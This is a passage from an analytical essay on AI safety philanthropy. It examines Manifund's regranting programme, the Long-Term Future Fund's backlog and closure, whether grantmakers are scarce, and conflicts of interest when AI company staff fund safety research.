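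Manifund picked Timaeus as its example after seeing how well it had done. That matters less because Manifund compares this one success with the cost of the whole programme, just as investors expect a few successes to pay for everything else. But the conclusion then depends on one rather uncertain number, the 20% share of Resolution credited to Timaeus. Manifund regards 20% as conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. If the right share were below about 14%, the stake would be worth less than the programme's budget.

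The calculation also seems to ignore dilution. When a company sells new shares, the earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Manifund assumes that donors bought the same fraction of Timaeus each year but doesn't say what that fraction was. If it was 20%, the new shares sold in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have cut the original stake to about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The $7.6 million would then be about $3.9 million, which doesn't cover the budget either.

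A more basic problem is that later funding is a cost, not a result. A company's valuation at least reflects what investors expect to earn from it, whereas a grant is money a charity is about to spend. If two groups produced equally good research and one spent ten times as much, that group would score ten times higher by this method. Part of the increase probably also reflects more money entering the field, since Coefficient alone planned to more than double its AI safety giving between 2025 and 2026.

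The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without the regrants. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund's own review, Richardson (2025) thought that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway and that the main benefit was starting several months sooner. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, is "pretty sure" the regrants helped it win later grants. A few extra months of Timaeus's work could be worth far more or far less than $7.6 million, a figure Manifund published while raising money for its next round. A stronger case for the grant is that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who knew the field well and had mentored Hoogland, backed a promising group early and quickly. Abramovitch, the trader, added $10,000.

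Richardson deserves some credit for also naming three regrants that he thought were a poor fit:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research organisation, for a new test of AI capabilities. Epoch already had large funders, the details were confidential, and Richardson worried that the test might help companies build more powerful AI.
- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a publishing platform run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson thought that donors who wanted to support his organisation could simply give to it. Hendrycks objected that the platform was only two weeks old and that an earlier grant would have been a fairer example.
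- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group that Richardson feared was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. Gleave stood by the grant, pointing out that SaferAI couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy and was one of very few such groups with any influence in the EU.

Austin Chen, who co-runs Manifund, said that other funders could have made these grants, but stressed that they weren't necessarily bad. He noticed that all of them were large, went to established organisations, and were each made by a single, extremely busy regrantor. Together they came to $550,000, roughly a sixth of everything Manifund's regrantors had given by then. Busy people with large budgets are apparently tempted to fund organisations they already know, although regranting is meant to do the opposite.

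### How large a budget justifies the time?

Five hours a month is 60 hours a year. If those hours would otherwise be worth $100 each, the regrantor's time costs $6,000, and the grants have to do at least that much more good than the same money would have done in a well-run fund. Dividing the cost of the time by the budget gives the improvement needed to break even:

| Annual budget | Time worth $100 an hour | Time worth $300 an hour |
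|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 60% | 180% |
| $50,000 | 12% | 36% |
| $100,000 | 6% | 18% |

A rate of $100 an hour may be too high for an engineer with a free evening and no better way to help, while even $300 may be too low for a leading safety researcher. But a researcher who hears about good projects at work might not need the full 60 hours. If a self-funded regrantor with $50,000 pays Manifund a 5% fee, only $47,500 is left to grant, and the improvement needed at $100 an hour rises from 12% to about 18%.

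At $100,000, the time looks easy to justify if the regrantor has any real advantage, because projects probably differ in value by much more than 6%. At $10,000, five hours a month is almost certainly too much. That donor could still spend ten hours a year on one or two people whose work they know well, which would need an improvement of only 10%, and leave everything else to a fund. Abramovitch's hour and a half with the journalism centre would be worth $150 at this rate, or 2% of his $7,500 grant, not counting the time he spent finding and reading about the centre.

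The practice regrantors get could justify some extra hours. Becker found that being responsible for other people's money, in front of his peers, made him question how he chose his own donations. He decided to stop his recurring gifts and give larger sums less often. But the break-even figures are only a minimum, and a regrantor with poor judgement could spend all 60 hours and still do worse than the fund.

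## Can people with another job judge grants well enough?

A regrantor who has a busy month at work can make no grants, but the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund didn't have that option, because anyone could apply and every applicant was waiting for an answer. The fund made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until August 2026, mostly for AI safety in the later years. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, and most of the people who chose them had other jobs.

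### The Long-Term Future Fund's backlog

Asya Bergal, writing as abergal (2023), gives the fullest account of the fund's problems in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. She chaired the fund from February 2021 and also worked at Open Philanthropy. Managers generally spent 3–10 hours a week on the fund, and Bergal thought their hours might be falling even as applications multiplied.

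| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Total granted | $1.3 million | $9.1 million |
| Share approved | 16% | 30% |
| Average grant | $38,000 | $35,000 |

The fund's median reply time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days. The mean across its whole history was 54 days, because a few people had waited far longer. A delay like that can decide whether a project happens. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and got funding from Coefficient to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and a Coefficient grantmaker thinks they would probably have gone elsewhere if the reply had been slower.

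Bergal blamed the fund's structure, though she also took a fair share of the blame herself. Even very conscientious people found it hard to juggle the fund with their main jobs. They had no boss, so nobody could count on them, or on her, to work regular hours and keep track of deadlines. She had also replaced three application rounds a year with a form that was always open. She still thought this had brought in good projects that other funders missed, but managers could no longer set aside a few busy weeks and then forget about the fund. After FTX collapsed, more people applied and each decision mattered more, because there was less money elsewhere.

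Turnover made this worse. People kept leaving to concentrate on their other work, and the time Bergal spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had been at the fund. Lowering the hiring bar didn't help, because when she didn't trust a manager's summary, she felt she had to read the whole application herself. A part-timer who is still learning can therefore take up more of the chair's time than they save.

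It's harder to tell whether the grants got worse. Bergal had no particular reason to think they had, and she still considered several of them great, including funding for SERI MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, evaluated the fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for its recommendations, according to the group's *Effective Altruism Funds*. But the share of applications the fund approved had nearly doubled. The applicants may have been better, or the fund may have lowered its bar because it had more to give. Managers may also have reviewed applications less carefully. Ten people working five hours a week would have had less than three hours for each application. Outsiders couldn't easily check the quality of the grants, because Bergal had stopped requiring detailed reports and 11% of the money went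 to unpublished grants.

Rebecca Kagan, a former manager who replied to Bergal, thought the lack of time did affect who got money. She said busy managers relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of an applicant, so they were much more likely to fund someone they knew than a promising stranger. They also found it hard to make large grants to ambitious new organisations, which take a long time to assess, and tended to fund individuals instead. When the Long-Term Future Fund took questions on the EA Forum in December 2020, another manager, Oliver Habryka, admitted that if a new group grew to a budget of $1 million a year, the fund couldn't evaluate it well enough to justify paying for even half of that.

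Kagan wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise. Bergal's experience with weaker hires seems to count against this, but those hires were presumably part-time too, and Kagan says managers got little training or guidance. The same people might have done well if they had worked full-time with some support.

Joel Becker, the junior regrantor, asked Bergal why she found it so hard to recruit when the Future Fund and Manifund had apparently found part-time grantmakers quite easily. Bergal answered that regranting was a different job. Regrantors make the grants they are most excited about, whenever they like, while her managers had to spend a certain number of hours each week on whatever applications had come in. Adam Gleave, for instance, had left the fund but was now a regrantor at Manifund.

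The fund could have turned its managers into regrantors too. Bergal thought this might be better overall, but she expected it to miss many good proposals that came through the application form. It would probably also have made the fund more insular, because regrantors who choose when to act will mostly fund people they already know, and an open form is most useful to applicants they don't know.

### From volunteers to a full-time team

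Bergal's predecessor, Matt Wage, earned to give in finance and later chaired the fund, but it isn't clear whether he still worked in finance while he was chair. He took a job on Wall Street and was giving away about half his income, according to The World's *How to put the charity back in charity* (2015). Princeton Alumni Weekly described him as an arbitrage trader. He joined the fund's team in 2018 and became its chair in mid-2019, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019). The managers were all volunteers in late 2020, so he presumably had another income, but the descriptions of his trading date from about 2015.

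Even if he did, there was much less work then. Five managers shared about 50 applications in each of three rounds a year, or about ten each. Someone with a demanding job could plausibly handle that, as long as the rounds didn't clash with a busy time at work.

When the Centre for Effective Altruism introduced the team in 2018, a forum commenter asked what qualified its members to judge research grants. Matt Fallshaw, the first chair, was a company founder who also spent nearly half his time on projects at MIRI, an AI safety research institute. He replied that the team would consult experts whenever it didn't know enough. The commenter still wanted expert researchers to assess every project, arguing that only they could tell whether a method was feasible and whether another group was already doing the work. Fallshaw's approach seems reasonable when each member has ten applications, but asking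 experts takes time, which the managers later didn't have.

The fund began looking for a full-time chair in October 2023 (Linch, calebp and abergal, 2023, *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*). By 2025 it was making only 20 grants a year. In August 2026 its managers closed it, and EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. EA Funds believes that a full-time team will help it reply quickly and reliably, but there is little sign of this so far. In November, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Lundin was still the only full-time employee, with two part-time advisers. The new fund gave a response time of six to eight weeks, longer than the old fund's median, and warned on its application form that waits could be longer still. EA Funds had said that the first few months would be bumpy, so it's too early to judge the change.

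The Long-Term Future Fund's old managers still believed in part-time grantmaking, and several plan to continue it elsewhere. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's last leader, Caleb Parikh, explains that they had other valuable things to do and that their most unusual grants caused legal difficulties. He concedes that dedicated staff are better at processing many small applications. But he thinks full-time grantmakers spend too little time on research or building organisations to form deep views of their own, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that are out of fashion. The fund had therefore relied on people who mostly did the kind of work it funded.

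This is a good defence of some part-timers, but it doesn't apply much to a banker. An AI safety researcher who assesses grants on Fridays learns about research in their job the rest of the week, which a banker doesn't. Someone who earns to give outside AI would need to have followed some part of the field closely for years, or to assess only applicants whose work they already know.

### Is there a shortage of grantmakers?

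If good grantmakers are scarce, even a few hours from a competent amateur could be valuable. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimated that there were the equivalent of 30–60 full-time AI safety grantmakers worldwide, though he spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. He had just spent two and a half years at Coefficient, where he regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough get rejected or sit in the queue, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

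Luke Muehlhauser made a similar case in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which he wrote in May 2026 while recruiting for Coefficient. He writes that a new full-time grantmaker there would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. His staff were also doing more active grantmaking, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging proposals.

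The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits people who have been in the community for a while, sometimes including the blogger Scott Alexander, to investigate applicants for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars. Alexander found this confusing. He argued that if this is easy and works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it's hard, the fund is doing harm and should stop. He named five organisations, including Apollo and METR, that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use.

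The fund doesn't need to trust each evaluator completely, because donors choose which evaluators' project rankings to follow and how much weight to give each one. In the main 2026 round, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, twelve part-time evaluators worked on recommendations that came to $63 million, or about $5 million each. Even if each had worked full-time for two months, that would be about $16,000 an hour. Muehlhauser's new grantmaker, moving $30 million in a 2,000-hour year, would move about $15,000 an hour. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka started, uses the same method with 15 part-time evaluators and expects to grant about $45 million in its first round.

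The fund's speed doesn't show that its evaluators judged well, though. Muehlhauser replied that he knew things about some of its grantees that made him doubtful, and wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have chosen them. Other grantees were ones Coefficient also liked, but they wanted a wider range of funders or were waiting for its staff to get to them. As far as he knew, practically all of the fund's grants went to groups that had applied, so its evaluators weren't doing the slow work of creating new groups.

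That seems a fair answer to Alexander. A month or two may well be enough to judge an organisation with a public record, especially if Coefficient has already looked into it, but finding a founder for an organisation that doesn't exist yet is a different task. This is awkward for part-timers, because Coefficient is putting more of its effort into creating new organisations, and Kagan saw busy managers struggle to fund ambitious ones.

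The 2026 round had other problems. The company that organises it admitted that its process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and it didn't go ahead with some of the grants the evaluators had recommended. Three days after announcing the results, the fund withdrew one recommendation because it had just learned of public statements by the recipient. A more thorough background check might have found those statements, but the organisers seem to have caused most of the problems.

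Marcus Abramovitch doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He assumed about 1,400 full-time AI safety workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If the average organisation has ten people, a figure he got by asking Claude, each grantmaker has only about three grants to make. Many safety workers are also at companies or in government and don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it made more sense to count the people who could be working in the field if someone funded them. Abramovitch wasn't convinced. He thought that if there is more money than good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should do direct work.

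His ratio can't show whether good proposals are going unread, as Hazell says he saw. It does make the case for hiring depend more on active grantmaking, and another commenter, Aaron Scher, hadn't seen evidence to justify much confidence in how well such grantmaking works. Many people want the job. A forum user posted a rejection email in which Coefficient said over 1,500 people had applied. Muehlhauser's explanation is that too few applicants are good enough and managers don't have time to train weaker ones, and Bergal found much the same.

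Part-timers could still help evaluate grants without making the final decisions. One commenter pointed out that funders in other fields routinely use part-time outside reviewers. A machine-learning engineer could spend an evening checking whether a proposed experiment makes sense, while full-time staff assess the budget and the applicants.

Manifund makes the bolder claim that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Any one person's contacts and expertise cover only part of the field, so plenty of people know of a few good opportunities that a professional would miss. This is plausible, but Manifund was raising money for such people's budgets and gives only its own successes as evidence. Becker also found far fewer good grants through his network than he had expected. And if Hazell is right that professionals run out of time before they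 run out of good proposals, their last $100,000 may be nearly as good as the rest. In that case, an amateur can still help without beating them, by funding something good that would otherwise have stayed in the queue.

Judging projects as an amateur may also lead to a job. In its review of grantmaking as a career, 80,000 Hours recommends the path and says it may be the best way to have an impact for people well suited to it. It counts amateur evaluation, such as comments on LessWrong, blog posts about research papers and rough cost-effectiveness estimates for your own donations, as promising experience. A donor who writes up their reasoning carefully would have something to show an employer, even if the donations were small. But 80,000 Hours' main funder, Coefficient, is also the biggest employer of AI safety grantmakers, and its staff supplied many of the review's examples. 80,000 Hours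 discloses the funding at the top of the review.

### When AI company staff fund safety work

The people who know most about safety research often work for the companies whose products it examines, which is awkward now that Manifund is asking them to give their own money as well as other people's. In 2023, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and two other regrantors gave Apollo Research $335,000 of other people's money, and Apollo has since tested models for Anthropic before their release. Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere, so the three supplied only about a seventh of the total. The conflict of interest would be much more serious if Anthropic's staff provided most of the funding for a group that tests Anthropic's models.

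Critics on the EA Forum worry more about a shared outlook than about favours. Someone who has chosen to work at an AI company probably thinks the company should exist, and may give generously to technical research but very little to campaigns for a pause. One critic fears that people who want to shut down the race to build superintelligent AI will get squeezed out of the field. The writer he was replying to agreed that the money would probably go overwhelmingly to technical work, but still thought that work was worth pursuing and wanted other donors to fund lobbying and advocacy. This division seems sensible, provided there are enough other donors.

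Some funders have rules about conflicts of interest. The Astralis Foundation, Hazell's new employer, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Coefficient and Good Ventures sometimes invest in AI companies, but by default they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they have no financial interest in the policies they fund. Manifund couldn't adopt Astralis's rule without losing many of the regrantors it values most. An AI company employee who wants to give through Manifund could at least let someone else decide on grants to groups that test that company.

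Personal ties are harder to deal with. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it decided to send much of its remaining $3.7 million through Lightcone Commons, although Habryka was one of the fund's managers. Lightcone waived its 5% in fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A commenter on the fund's announcement welcomed this but thought the fees mattered less than the fact that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. Full-time grantmakers have friends in the field too, but if Kagan is right, people who are short of time rely on friends more.
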